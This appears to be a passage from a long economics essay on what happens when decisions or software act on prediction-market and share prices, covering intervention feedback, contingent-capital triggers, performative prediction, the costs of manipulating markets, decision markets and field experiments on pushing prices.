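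Bond, Goldstein and Prescott (2009), in *Market-Based Corrective Actions*, worked out how much a decision maker can learn from a price that already includes the expected decision. In their model, traders know exactly how healthy a company is, while the decision maker sees the price and has a rough estimate of its own. Suppose a supervisor wants to step in whenever a bank is worth less than 100, and stepping in adds 10 to the bank's value. A bank worth 95 on its own will trade at 105 because traders expect the supervisor to help, and a bank worth 105 on its own will trade at the same price because they expect no help. The supervisor can't tell the two banks apart from the price alone.

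A supervisor whose own estimate is accurate enough can always tell the two banks apart. If the estimate is never off by more than 4, it falls between 91 and 99 for the weaker bank and between 101 and 109 for the stronger one. If it can be off by 6, the two ranges overlap between 99 and 101. In general, the largest possible error must be less than half the value that the intervention adds. Slightly below that limit, Bond and colleagues found additional equilibria with mistaken interventions. A supervisor watching share prices may step in too often, and one watching the price of the bank's debt may step in too rarely.

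In the extreme case, where the software has only the price, the model has no equilibrium. Suppose two banks of different health trade at the same price. The software has to treat them alike, but then the healthier bank is worth more and the prices can't be equal. So every level of health must have its own price. But then the software can work out each bank's health and help exactly those worth less than 100, which puts the banks worth 95 and 105 back at the same price. Bond and colleagues interpret this as a breakdown of trade, in which market makers stop quoting prices over some range because they would lose money.

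A supervisor that commits in advance to act at particular prices can restore an equilibrium, but it will make some wrong decisions. In the model, the range of bank values over which the supervisor departs from its preferred action is at least as wide as the value the intervention adds. In the example, the intervention adds 10, so the supervisor might fail to help some banks worth between 90 and 100, or help some worth more than 100.

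One remedy in the model is a second contract that pays $1 if the supervisor intervenes, and it works no matter how poor the supervisor's own information is. The banks worth 95 and 105 have the same share price, but the intervention contract trades at $1 for the first and at zero for the second, so the two prices together identify the bank. Outsiders must be able to verify whether the supervisor intervened, which is often difficult. The result also relies on traders knowing the bank's true health, so it would be much less reassuring in a thin market.

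The problem disappears if the action lowers the bank's value, as a forced sale of its assets would. Weak banks then trade even lower, and each price corresponds to one level of health. This doesn't show that the credit rule is harmless, because the supervisor in Bond and colleagues' model works out what each price means before acting, while the lender's software only compares the price with 50 cents.

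Some evidence suggests that investors in real markets price in expected intervention. Bond and colleagues cite a 2001 study by DeYoung and others in which the price of weaker banks' debt rose after unexpectedly poor examination results. Bad news about a bank can raise the price of its debt if investors expect the authorities to intervene.

### Bank debt that converts at a trigger price

After the financial crisis of 2007–2009, several economists proposed contingent capital, a type of bank debt that turns into shares when the bank gets into trouble. One version would convert automatically when the bank's share price fell to a set level. Sundaresan and Wang (2015), in *On the Design of Contingent Capital with a Market Trigger*, argued that such a trigger could leave the bank with several possible share prices, or none.

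Their earlier working paper (Sundaresan and Wang, 2010) gives a simple arithmetic example. A bank owes 90 to ordinary bondholders and 10 to holders of contingent capital, and has one share outstanding. The contingent capital converts if the share price is 5 or less. Without conversion, the share is worth whatever remains after both debts are paid. With conversion, the bank owes only 90, but the old share splits the remainder with the new ones. The table adds two rows for a contract that issues two new shares.

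| New shares issued | Bank's assets | Share price without conversion | Share price with conversion | Prices that fit the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 106 | 6 | 4 | Both |
| 1 | 104 | 4 | 7 | Neither |
| 2 | 106 | 6 | 5.33 | 6 only |
| 2 | 104 | 4 | 4.67 | 4.67 only |

With three new shares, conversion is a bad deal for the shareholder, and the price can be either 4 with conversion or 6 without it, depending on which outcome traders expect. With one new share, conversion is a good deal for the shareholder, and no price satisfies the rule. A price of 4 requires conversion, but conversion would raise the price to 7, which is too high to trigger it. Two new shares avoid both problems because at the trigger price they are worth 10, the same as the debt they replace, so conversion transfers no value between the shareholder and the debt holders.

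This balance is hard to maintain before the debt is due, because the debt's market value changes. In another of Sundaresan and Wang's examples, the bank's assets may end up at 80, 100 or 120, and the contingent capital is worth only 5.83 today. Two shares worth 5 each are now worth more than the debt they replace, and share prices of 6.67 and 4.17 both fit the rule. In a longer simulation that checked the trigger once a day, the bank's shares could be worth from 5.86 to 6.46 when its assets were worth 100.

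Sundaresan and Wang concluded that a single equilibrium price requires a contract under which nobody expects to gain or lose from conversion. This would rule out terms that punish shareholders for the bank's risk-taking. But Pennacchi and Tchistyi (2019), in *On Equilibrium When Contingent Capital Has a Market Trigger*, found an error in the proof and showed that such terms can produce a single price. Glasserman and Nouri (2016), in *Market-Triggered Changes in Capital Structure*, had independently reached a similar result. Both results assume continuous trading, which lets the price adjust in anticipation of the trigger.

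Under the contract with three new shares, there are four shares after conversion. If the ordinary bonds are always worth 90, each of those shares is worth 5 when the bank's assets are worth 110. As the assets decline toward 110, traders anticipate the conversion and the share price falls to 5. By the time the assets reach 106, the debt has already converted and the price is 4. The alternative price of 6 is impossible, because the debt would have had to remain unconverted as the assets fell past 110. If traders had expected conversion to come later, they would have foreseen a sudden loss at that point and sold beforehand, which would have set off the trigger earlier.

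For a single price to exist, Glasserman and Nouri require the trigger to push the price further in the direction it was moving when it crossed the threshold. The credit rule meets this condition because a rising chance of failure causes the cut, which raises that chance further. The rescue rule doesn't, so continuous trading would not give it a correct price.

Under the credit rule, the surviving price could well be the bad one. If the argument carries over, a company in gradual decline would lose its credit as soon as its chance of failing without credit reached 50%. The company in the example has a 70% chance of failing without credit, so it is past that point. The contract would trade at 70 cents, even though the company would have only a 20% chance of failing if it kept its credit.

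Trading in real event markets is also not continuous. News arrives suddenly, one trade can move a thin market by several cents, and software may check the price once an hour. Glasserman and Nouri find that several equilibria are possible when time moves in steps, so the original worry probably still applies to much of the software that would use these prices.

There has been little real-world data to settle this debate. Sundaresan and Wang report that, as of November 2011, no bank had issued contingent capital with a share-price trigger; Lloyds, for example, had used an accounting ratio. They do cite laboratory experiments by Davis, Prescott and Korenok, in which markets with several equilibria or none had more uncertainty and less efficient allocation.

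### Stable forecasts and good forecasts

Developers face a similar problem when they train a model on outcomes that its forecasts helped cause. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a forecast performative if it changes the thing it predicts. Their example is a bank that charges a higher interest rate to a borrower it considers risky, which makes the borrower more likely to default.

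A common response is to retrain the model whenever new data come in. Perdomo and colleagues call a model stable if retraining on the data it produces would leave it unchanged. In the credit example, a model that forecasts 20% and one that forecasts 70% are both stable. The original rescue example has no stable model. A forecast of 80% prompts rescues, 10% of companies fail, and retraining changes the forecast to 10%. The rescues then stop, 80% of companies fail, and retraining returns the forecast to 80%.

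Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining leads to a single stable model if the error measure is well behaved and the data don't respond too strongly to the model. For one probability scored by squared error, the chance of the event must change by less than one point for each one-point change in the forecast. The graded rescue rule meets this condition because the chance changes by only 0.7 points. Under this rule, a model that starts at 80% moves to 24%, then 63%, 36% and 55%, and eventually settles at 47%.

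A steeper rule can have a correct price that retraining never reaches. Suppose the chance of rescue rises from zero at a price of 40 cents to certainty at 60 cents. The correct price is about 49 cents, and well-informed traders might work it out. But in that range, each one-point rise in the forecast lowers the chance of failure by 3.5 points, and a model that starts at 80% will keep alternating between 80% and 10%.

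A stable forecast is not necessarily the most accurate one available. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. In one version of their formula, the coin lands heads 70% of the time if the forecast is 50%, and each further point in the forecast adds 0.2 points to the chance of heads. The stable forecast is 75%, which produces heads 75% of the time and has an expected squared error of 0.188. A forecast of 83% overstates the chance of heads, which rises only to 77%, but its expected squared error is lower, at 0.183, because it makes the coin more predictable.

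The same thing can happen with a company's credit if the company in the first example fails 95% of the time without a loan. A 20% forecast of failure keeps the credit in place and has an expected Brier score of 0.16, while a 95% forecast ends the credit and scores 0.0475. Both forecasts are stable and perfectly calibrated, but a developer who picks the model with the lower Brier score will pick the one that ruins the company, which is an example of Goodhart's law with accuracy as the target.

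Perdomo and colleagues also proved that the stable forecast and the most accurate one lie close together when outcomes respond gently to the forecast. That guarantee does not cover a threshold that abruptly changes the chance of failure by 75 percentage points. Even the most accurate forecast need not lead to a good outcome. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) discusses this problem after showing how to build predictors that influence outcomes and still match them so closely that no feasible computation can tell the predictions from the outcomes.

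*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works on the subject, gives less artificial examples from hospitals. A high predicted risk of death may lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient's death then confirms the prediction. A high predicted risk of readmission may lead to extra care that keeps the patient out of hospital, which makes a useful prediction look wrong. The review also describes lenders whose later training data include only the loans that earlier models approved, so the lenders never learn whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid.

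### Whether anyone responds to the price

All of these models assume that the price changes somebody's behavior. Nechepurenko, whose paper on the 2024 election markets appeared earlier, turns this assumption into a condition. If *O* is the outcome and *p* is the market price, Nechepurenko treats the price as socially consequential when

|∂*O*/∂*p*| × σ(*p*) > δ.

∂*O*/∂*p* is how much the outcome changes when the price changes, σ(*p*) is how much the price fluctuates, and δ is the size below which the effect is too small to matter. If ∂*O*/∂*p* is zero, the price doesn't affect the outcome. If it is negative, a higher price makes the predicted outcome less likely, as in the rescue example.

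The condition is less suited to fixed rules. Under the credit rule, the company loses its credit when the price reaches 50 cents, so a researcher who measured the response to prices between 15 and 35 cents would find no effect. If the price then rises to 70 cents and stays there, it barely fluctuates, and the condition suggests that it no longer matters, although the company still has no credit.

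Nechepurenko expects donors, party leaders and journalists to react to market prices far more than voters do, but acknowledges that the size of the effect is unknown. After the presidential debate in June 2024, the market-implied probability that Joe Biden would withdraw rose from about 19% to about 50% within a day. Donors could see that number, but they had also seen the debate, so it is impossible to tell from this episode how much the market added to their reaction.

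Evidence on voters suggests that the feedback is weak. The essay *When Predictions Become News* describes two ways in which election odds might affect the result. Voters might rally to the candidate who seems to be winning, or that candidate's supporters might grow complacent and stay at home. The essay then summarizes several studies, and the effects are small:

- Enos and Fowler studied the rerun of a Massachusetts legislative election that had ended in a tie. They told randomly chosen voters that the earlier race had come down to a single vote, and turnout barely changed.
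- Gerber and colleagues showed voters different poll results in large field experiments. People changed their minds about how close the race was, but hardly changed whether they voted.
- A study of Swiss referendums found a somewhat larger effect, with well-publicized close polls raising turnout by a few percentage points.

These results seriously challenge the idea that published odds routinely decide elections. Under the earlier formula, if each one-point rise in a candidate's price raised the chance of winning by 0.02 points, a candidate who would otherwise have a 50% chance would end up with about 51%. The experiments tested turnout and the closeness of a race, so they are weaker evidence about donors or about which candidate people choose. Still, it would be odd to assume a large effect on votes when such direct messages had so little effect on turnout.

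The objection is much weaker against a fixed rule, because the rule specifies the response. A voter who hears that a race is close can doubt it, forget it or decide that one vote won't matter. The lender's software cuts the credit whenever the price reaches 50 cents, whether or not anyone finds the price convincing. Human readers can also wait to see if a price lasts. After the June 2024 debate, Donald Trump's price on Polymarket jumped by 11 cents, but four hours later it was only 2 cents above its starting point. Nechepurenko therefore rates the jump as a weak signal. A program set to act at a price in the upper part of that jump could have done so before the price fell back.

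The effect of the automatic action on the outcome remains uncertain. Suppose the company borrows from ten lenders, and losing one of them raises its chance of failure from 20% to 25%. If only one lender uses the software, 20 cents is the only correct price, because a contract trading at 50 cents would trigger the cut but still be worth only 25 cents. If all ten lenders use the same threshold and losing all of them raises the chance of failure to 70%, there is again a second correct price. Traders pricing the contract and lenders interpreting the price would both need to know how many lenders follow the rule.

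## Models of when moving a price pays

When software acts on a price, anyone who wants the action has a reason to trade. In the port example, it cost about $44 on average to push the price up to the program's trigger. Whether a push is worth its cost depends mainly on how large the decision is compared with the market and how other traders respond.

### The manipulator's sum

A manipulator comes out ahead if

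*d* × *V* > *k* × *L*.

*V* is what the decision is worth to the manipulator, and *d* is how much the false price raises the chance of that decision. *L* is the average trading loss per push, and *k* is the number of pushes needed to hold the false price until the decision. Fees and tied-up cash add to the cost.

The loss is easy to calculate for the logarithmic market scoring rule, the automated market maker's formula introduced earlier. In *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, Hanson (2007) built it from a rule that scores each forecast as *b* times the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. Anyone can replace the current forecast, and receives the new forecast's score minus the old one's.

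With *b* = 100, a trader who moves the price from 50% to 80% gains 100 × ln(0.80 / 0.50) = $47.00 if the event happens and loses 100 × ln(0.50 / 0.20) = $91.63 if it doesn't. If the true probability was 50%, the trader loses $22.31 on average.

The trader experiences this as an ordinary purchase. In the version that Brown and McCormick (2026), in *Carroll Mechanisms*, set out, the program keeps a running total

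*C* = *b* × ln(e^(*y*/*b*) + e^(*n*/*b*)),

with *y* and *n* as before, and a trade costs the change in *C*. The push to 80% buys about 139 contracts for $91.63. Other pushes cost very different amounts:

| Push from 50% to | Contracts bought | Cash needed | Average loss if 50% was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 41 | $22 | $2 |
| 80% | 139 | $92 | $22 |
| 95% | 294 | $230 | $83 |

With *b* = 10,000, every dollar figure is a hundred times larger, so a trader who pushes the price to 80% spends $9,163 and loses $2,231. In either market, reaching a trigger close to the honest price costs very little.

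Suppose the decision is worth $20,000 to the manipulator in the larger market. If a committee reads the price and has a 5% chance of changing its mind, the push is worth $1,000 and costs $2,231, so it doesn't pay. If a fixed rule acts whenever the price reaches 80%, the same push is worth the full $20,000, which is more than eight times its cost.

Deepening the market is an expensive defense. For one push to cost $20,000, *b* would have to be about 90,000. The sponsor of the market maker could then lose about $62,000, or roughly $3.10 for every dollar the decision is worth to the manipulator. A lender that takes its price from someone else's exchange doesn't pay for that depth, and the exchange may not know about the lender's rule.

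### What other traders add to the cost

Other traders can make the push much more expensive. With *b* = 100, someone who knows that the chance is still 50% can bring the price back from 80% by spending $47 on No contracts, and will gain $22.31 on average, a return of 47%. The manipulator pays for that gain and must lose another $22.31 on average to restore the false price.

A rule that averages the price over a day gives other traders time to bet against the manipulator and correct the price. If they corrected it every ten minutes, the manipulator would need 144 pushes to hold it at 80% for the whole day. In a market where each push loses $22 on average, the manipulator would lose about $3,200 in total and would need about $13,200 in cash. If the rule instead checked the price once a day, the manipulator would need only one push, just before the check.

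In *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy*, Hanson and Oprea (2009) used a standard trading model, named after the economist Albert Kyle, and added a trader who is willing to lose money to move the price toward a private target. If the other traders know roughly where the target is, they allow for the expected push, so the average target has no effect on the price. Greater uncertainty about the target can make the price more accurate on average, because it makes being informed more profitable.

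Suppose the price with *b* = 100 jumps from 50% to 80%, and it is equally likely that someone has learned that the chance is 80% or that a manipulator has been buying and the chance is still 50%. A trader who can't tell which is true estimates the chance at 65%, moves the price there and gains $6.09 on average. A trader who investigates first will bet only if the chance is still 50%, and will gain $22.31 half the time, or $11.16 on average. The investigation is worth about $5, or about $500 in the larger market. Without the possible manipulator it would be worth nothing, because the trader would already know that the chance was 80%. Someone who investigates may also discover facts that nobody had traded on, so the price can end up more accurate than it would have been without a manipulator.

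The blog post *Rah Price Manipulators* describes manipulators as noise traders, people whose trades carry no information about the event, and for that reason welcomes rich manipulators to climate futures markets.

The argument works only if informed traders with enough money suspect that someone is pushing the price. Hanson and Oprea's model has no limits on traders' budgets and no trading costs, and everyone knows how strongly the manipulator wants to move the price. In a thin market on an obscure company's bankruptcy, probably no one would investigate to earn $5. Even if prices are more accurate on average, they can still be wrong briefly, and that can set off an automatic trigger.

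*Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) simulated an election market in which traders had noisy information and limited budgets of different sizes, then added a "whale", a rich trader with a biased estimate. The market usually corrected itself quickly, but the whale could shift the price for a time, in proportion to its share of the market's money. The shift lasted longer if other traders learned slowly or copied the price. As an illustration, if the price is an average of beliefs weighted by wealth, a whale with 20% of the money who overestimates the chance by 30 points raises the price by 6 points.

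Hanson and Oprea's model depends on traders betting against the manipulator, but a trader who treats a price jump as news and copies it pushes the price further in the manipulator's direction. The Iowa Electronic Markets' $500 cap kept out large traders, whereas Kalshi announced in 2024 that it could handle single trades of up to $100 million.

Evidence from actual trading is also mixed. Deck, Lin and Porter (2011) found that well-funded manipulators could ruin a laboratory market's accuracy. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) found that other traders only partly reversed deliberate price moves in a field experiment.

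### When the decision makes the bet pay

In the cases so far, moving the price costs the manipulator money, which they accept in order to influence the decision. Sometimes the resulting decision makes the bet itself profitable.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, 2018) helps to separate these cases by describing four ways a measure can fail once people use it to make decisions. In the adversarial variant, someone with different goals exploits the measure. In the causal variant, acting on the measure changes the causal relationship that made it useful. The other two variants need no opponent and no feedback. In the regressional variant, picking the highest measurements also picks the largest errors. In the extremal variant, a relationship that holds in ordinary conditions may break down in extreme ones.

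Pushing a price from 50% to 80% while the event's chance stays at 50% is purely adversarial. Under the lender's credit rule, the causal variant also applies, because a price of 50 cents raises the company's chance of failing from 20% to 70%.

With *b* = 100, moving that company's contract from 20 to 50 cents requires buying 139 contracts for $47. If the software ignored the price, those contracts would be worth about $28 on average, and the manipulator would lose $19. But the software cuts the company's credit, so the contracts are worth $97 on average, and the manipulator makes $50 without any other financial stake in the company. Other traders who know about the cut have no reason to push the price back down.

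Goldstein and Guembel (2008), in *Manipulation and the Allocational Role of Prices*, found a similar profit in the stock market, even when everyone else interprets prices rationally. Their manipulator sells a firm's shares short, borrowing and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less. The firm's manager watches the trading for clues about whether a planned investment is good.

Suppose the investment is equally likely to gain 30 or lose 20. It is worth 5 on average, so without further news the firm would go ahead. A speculator has a 90% chance of knowing which result to expect. There are two rounds of trading. In each round an unrelated trader buys, sells or does nothing, with equal probability, and the market maker sees only the combined orders.

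The speculator sells on bad news, so the firm cancels the investment if the orders reveal that the speculator has been selling. A speculator who knows nothing can imitate this by selling one share short in each round:

- With probability 2/3, the first round's orders reveal the selling. The price immediately falls to zero, the firm cancels and the speculator makes nothing.
- With probability 2/9, the selling shows only in the second round. The speculator has already sold one share at 10.67, and it is worth nothing after the cancellation, so the profit is 10.67.
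- With probability 1/9, the selling never shows and the firm invests. The first share, sold at 10.67, is worth 5 on average, and the second sells for exactly what it is worth. The profit is 5.67.

The speculator's average profit is 3. About 1.9 of it comes from the price of 10.67, which is high because the market expects trading to reveal whether the investment is good. The speculator knows that this time there is nothing to reveal. The other 1.1 comes from getting a worthwhile investment cancelled.

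Buying without information doesn't work in this model. It pushes the firm into investments it should have rejected, which lowers the value of the shares the buyer holds. An event contract gives a trader more choice, because they can bet on failure by buying Yes.

The manipulation depends on the market usually being well informed. If the speculator had information less than a third of the time, selling would be too weak a sign of bad news to make the firm cancel, and the strategy would fail. A long record of accurate prices could therefore make manipulation more effective.

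In Goldstein and Guembel's model, the firm is still better off following the market despite the manipulation. In their example, the investment opportunity is worth about 12.6 on average if the firm follows the market and 5 if it ignores it. If manipulation made following the market harmful overall, the manager would stop doing so and the manipulator's profit would disappear, whereas a system with a fixed rule would keep following the market until someone changed the rule.

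Two possible remedies keep some of the market's information. Speculators with genuine bad news expect to earn more from short selling than those without any, so a moderate charge on short sales might drive out only the manipulators. The firm could also commit to investing despite moderate selling and cancelling only after heavy selling. An uninformed short seller would then risk having to buy back shares in a firm that had gone ahead with a good investment, but the firm would also make some bad investments under this policy.

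Traders may also bet less against a manipulated price when decisions depend on it. *Feedback Effects, Asymmetric Trading, and the Limits to Arbitrage* (Edmans, Goldstein and Jiang, 2015) describes a trader who has bad news about a project but may not sell, because selling would alert the manager, who would fix the problem and raise the share price. Bad news therefore reaches prices more slowly than good news. A contractor who stands to earn a large fee from a bad project could exploit this by buying shares to push the price up, since traders who know the project is bad have less reason to sell.

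### Markets that choose between options

A decision market uses prices to choose between actions. Robin Hanson proposed running a separate market on the result of each action, taking the action with the best forecast, and cancelling all bets on the others. This design gives traders a reason to mislead even if they don't care which action is chosen.

In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues describe a manager choosing between two software developers. Market prices imply a 60% chance of finishing a project on time with developer A and an 80% chance with developer B. An expert believes the right figures are 70% and 80%. If the expert reports honestly, the manager hires B, cancels the bets on A and pays the expert nothing for improving A's forecast. So the expert reports 70% for A but pushes B down to 69%, and the manager hires A.

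With *b* = 100, the expert earns $2.16 on average from correcting A's forecast. The false bets against B cost nothing because the manager cancels them. To earn this, the expert lowers the project's chance of finishing on time from 80% to 70%. This is a form of adversarial Goodhart in which choosing A also removes the evidence that would have shown B's forecast to be false.

According to Chen and colleagues, Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule can make honest forecasts the best choice for every trader if the decision maker always takes the action with the best forecast.

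To remedy this, Chen and colleagues give every action some chance of being chosen and divide each score by the probability of the action taken. Suppose the manager hires the favorite 90% of the time and the other developer 10% of the time. Correcting A's forecast then earns the expert $2.16 on average whichever developer is the favorite, because a score that counts only one time in ten is ten times as large. Pushing B down to 69% no longer affects that payment, but it now costs the expert $3.07 on average because the manager will sometimes hire B and score the false forecast. Chen and colleagues proved that any decision market with these incentives for honesty needs some randomness of this kind.

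The manager has to hire the worse developer one time in ten, which lowers the project's chance of success from 80% to 79%. The sponsor's maximum loss also rises. For a market that starts at 50% with *b* = 100, it goes from $69 to $693 if the less likely action has a 10% chance of being chosen, and to about $6,900 if that chance is 1%. Chen and colleagues also doubt that a manager would hire the worse developer when the time came. Software could follow through more easily, but a lender would have to explain to healthy companies why it had cut their credit at random.

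Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, later showed how to run such a market through ordinary contract trading, with the same expected payoffs. It is less clear whether the randomness is worthwhile. Teschner's experiment in *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* suggests that randomness may only add noise if manipulation isn't much of a problem in practice.

The remedy covers profits made inside the market, and Chen and colleagues leave out outside payoffs, such as a bribe from developer A. Hiring the favorite 90% of the time instead of always reduces *d* from 1 to 0.8 in the manipulator's calculation. That reduction would hardly discourage someone who stands to gain $20,000 and only has to move the price in a small market.

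### Traders who can decide the outcome

Some traders can change the event they are betting on. A software engineer can delay a release, and a legislator can change a vote. In *Trading On A Rigged Game*, Chakraborty and Das model this with two people, Alice and Bob, who each have some private evidence and later vote Yes or No. The contract pays the average of their votes. Alice trades first. Bob may or may not trade, and if he doesn't, he votes according to his evidence.

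If Bob is unlikely to trade, Alice tries to predict his vote, and her price is a fair forecast of the result. If he is likely to trade, the two can cooperate without speaking. With the logarithmic rule, Alice moves the price from 50% to 80% and plans to vote Yes. Bob sees this, moves the price to 100% and votes Yes too, regardless of his evidence.

With *b* = 100, Alice makes $47.00 and Bob makes $22.31, which add up to the most the sponsor can lose. Alice stops at 80% because Bob would earn more by voting against her if she pushed the price any higher. When Alice knows nothing about Bob's evidence, they collude this way once his chance of trading exceeds 20%.

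The final price of 100% is perfectly accurate, but it reveals little about what Alice and Bob knew. If the votes were meant to rate a teacher or approve a product, a program trained on those prices would learn from a result the market had corrupted. With many voters, each person has less influence on the result and less temptation to manipulate it.

A trader can also influence an outcome without a vote, as *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) found with five-minute Bitcoin contracts. A deeper market makes a false price more expensive to create, but it also makes this kind of manipulation more profitable, because a trader can buy more contracts before the price moves. With *b* = 10,000, Alice and Bob would share about $6,900 instead of $69.

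## Experiments that deliberately moved prices

Economic models differ on how quickly traders correct a false price because they are based on different assumptions about what traders know. Several researchers have tested this by moving prices themselves. An outsider often can't tell a manipulator from someone with news, but an experimenter who trades at random knows that the trade contained no information and can observe how other traders respond.

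### Laboratory markets

Hanson, Oprea and Porter (2006) used a laboratory market in which a share paid one of three amounts. Half the traders learned one amount it would not pay, and the other half learned the other, so the traders could identify the payout only by combining their information. Without manipulators, trading brought the price to the correct amount. The experimenters then gave some traders a bonus that rose with the median price. Deck, Lin and Porter (2011) report in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* that the manipulation didn't work because the other traders knew which way the manipulators wanted to push the price and allowed for it.

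*Rah Price Manipulators* cites this experiment as support for Hanson and Oprea's theory that manipulators can make prices more accurate. The result supports a weaker claim, because a market can resist manipulators without its prices becoming more accurate.

In 2007 Oprea and colleagues ran a harder version of the experiment. The share was worth either 0 or 100, and each trader received a private clue that was right two times in three. Observers watched the trading and guessed the share's value, and manipulators earned a bonus for each observer who guessed a particular target value. The manipulators tried to move the price, but the observers guessed as accurately as they did without manipulators.

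Manipulators in both experiments had little reason to try hard, because they bore their own trading losses and each would have preferred to let the others move the price. Deck and colleagues removed both restraints. Only one manipulator was active at a time, and that person knew the true value, had plenty of cash and earned money only when forecasters watching the market bet on the wrong outcome.

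The eight ordinary traders again had clues that were right two times in three. If six of the eight clues point to an event, someone who could see them all would put its chance at 94%. A trader who sees only one of those six can justify no more than 67% and has to infer the other clues from other people's trades. Traders would find it hard to distinguish a manipulator's trade from one based on a clue.

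This time, the manipulators destroyed the market's ability to combine the clues and misled the forecasters. They did it mainly through completed trades, while the standing offers to buy and sell remained informative, so a program that read only the last trade would have been easier to fool than one that also read the order book. In an experiment by Veiga and Vorsatz (2010), which Deck and colleagues summarize, however, a robot that bought early and sold late sometimes raised the average price but had no significant effect on the last price. Neither the last price nor the average price is therefore safe against every kind of manipulator.

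Deck and colleagues ran only one session of 20 trading periods with manipulators, who were active in 16 of them, and designed it to favor the manipulators. Their experiment is good evidence that manipulation can succeed, but it doesn't show how often it would. Manipulators who don't care about trading losses are less artificial than they sound, because someone who stands to gain $20,000 from a decision may not care much about losing $22 on the trade.

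In *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets*, Choo, Kaplan and Zultan studied how managers use market prices to choose policies. The managers made too little use of prices when manipulators were present. Suspicion of manipulation also led them to choose worse policies, even when there was none. Software that treats the price as ground truth has the opposite weakness, because it relies on a manipulated price as much as an unmanipulated one.

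### The racetrack and the Iowa markets

At a racetrack, bets go into a common pool, and a horse's odds depend on its share of the money. If bettors have put $20,000 on a race, including $2,000 on one horse, another $1,000 on that horse raises its share from 10% to about 14%. In *Can Asset Markets Be Manipulated?*, Camerer (1998) reports making bets of $500 and $1,000 and then cancelling them. He compared each horse he bet on with another that had similar odds. The bets visibly moved the odds, but their net effect on other people's betting was close to zero.

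According to Rasooly and Rozzi, the effect vanished within about 20 minutes. This does not show that bettors corrected the odds, because Camerer had cancelled the bets after about 12 minutes. Once that money left the pool, the odds would have gone back by themselves unless other bettors had reacted. The experiment tested whether a false price attracts followers, not whether bettors would correct one that was left in place.

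Camerer's 1996 working paper concluded that bettors had not mistaken the experimental bets for information, but the published version concluded that some had and others hadn't, and that their reactions roughly canceled out. If the published version is right, a crowd with a few more bettors who followed the experimental bets might have behaved quite differently.

In *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, Rhode and Strumpf (2006) left their money in the market. During the 2000 US presidential campaign, one of them made 11 planned attacks on the Iowa Electronic Markets, spending $3,116, or about 2% of all trading. He used a digit of the Dow Jones stock index to choose which party to buy, and traded late in the evening, when few people were watching, to give the false prices a better chance of lasting.

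Prices moved by about 4% on average in the first half hour, for example from 50 to 52 cents. Half of that change had reversed within two hours, and all of it within twelve. An automatic trigger could easily fire in that time, though such a brief distortion hardly matters to someone forecasting a November election.

Iowa's vote-share and winner-takes-all markets depended on the same votes, so Rhode and Strumpf could check whether traders mistook a push in one market for news. If they had, they should have moved the price in the other market too, but they barely did. When the experimenter pushed both markets at once, as someone with inside information might, prices took about a day to recover. Attacks in the second half of the campaign also took about a day to wear off, even though the market had grown by then. Rhode and Strumpf suggest that the newer traders may have been less experienced.

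Eleven attacks in one election are too few to detect a small lasting effect. They do show traders reversing most of the price change caused by an attack, in a market with about a thousand active participants who could all read the same polls.

### Pushing 817 markets on Manifold

Rasooly and Rozzi ran a far larger experiment on Manifold, a site with thousands of markets, most of them created by users. Manifold had about 10,000 active users at the time. They traded in mana, a currency they could buy at 100 for a dollar and convert into charitable donations but not back into cash. An automated market maker set the prices, which had a good calibration record.

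Between December 2023 and April 2024, the researchers randomly divided 817 markets into three groups. In one group they bought Yes until the price rose by 5 percentage points, in another they bought No until it fell by 5, and they left the third alone. Every market had at least 10 traders and at least 30 days left to run, and the average number of traders was 27. They skipped any market where moving the price would have cost more than 200 mana, or $2. They recorded the prices every hour for 30 days and once more after 60 days.

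Because the direction of each push was random, news should have affected the markets pushed up and those pushed down equally on average. The gap between the two groups' average prices therefore measures how much of the pushes' effect remained.

| Time after the push | Gap between the groups | Share of the push left |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 points | 100% |
| 7 days | 7.5 points | 75% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 69% |
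| 60 days | 5.6 points | 56% |

Traders undid a quarter of the push in the first week, only another 6% of it over the next three weeks, and a further 13% in the second month. The 60-day figure is the least certain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 8 points. By then 46 of the markets had settled at zero or one, so the early push could no longer affect their prices. In the 771 markets still open, the gap was 5.9 points.

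Suppose a program acts whenever a price is at least 50 cents, and someone pushes a contract from 47 to 52 cents. If the push faded at the average rate, the price would still be just above 50 cents after a month and just below it after two. Individual markets surely varied a lot around that average, and traders may have fully reversed the push in some of them.

Rasooly and Rozzi explain the slow recovery with a model of cautious traders who disagree about the probability. When a push takes the price from 50% to 55%, a trader who believes 60% expects less profit from Yes and holds fewer contracts. One who believes 52% switches from Yes to No, and one who believes 40% buys more No. These trades all lower the price, but each further bet puts more money at risk for a smaller expected gain, so the traders stop before the price returns to 50%. In a simulation with 11 traders whose beliefs were spread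 evenly from 0 to 100%, trading reversed only about 40% of the push.

The price recovers more slowly if traders treat it as evidence and move their own estimates toward it. If they adopt the price completely, it does not recover. The push is least likely to last when all traders start with the same estimate, because then nobody is willing to hold Yes at 55%.

### What made a market harder to move

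Some of the Manifold markets recovered much faster than others. The table shows, for each kind of market, how far traders had reversed the price change after a week.

| Kind of market | Undone if yes | Undone if no |
|---|---|---|
| Some trading in the previous 24 hours | 51% | 19% |
| Same question on Metaculus | 47% | 23% |
| At least the median number of traders | 33% | 17% |
| At least the median number of comments | 31% | 16% |
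| At least the median total volume | 31% | 19% |

Only about 9% of the Manifold markets were on questions that also had a probability on Metaculus, a forecasting site, which traders could compare with Manifold's price. The difference for recent trading was the only one significant at the usual 5% level. The differences for having a Metaculus probability, for traders and for comments were significant only at the 10% level, and the difference for total volume could easily be chance.

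All five comparisons do point the way the model predicts, and I would expect most of them to hold up in a larger sample.

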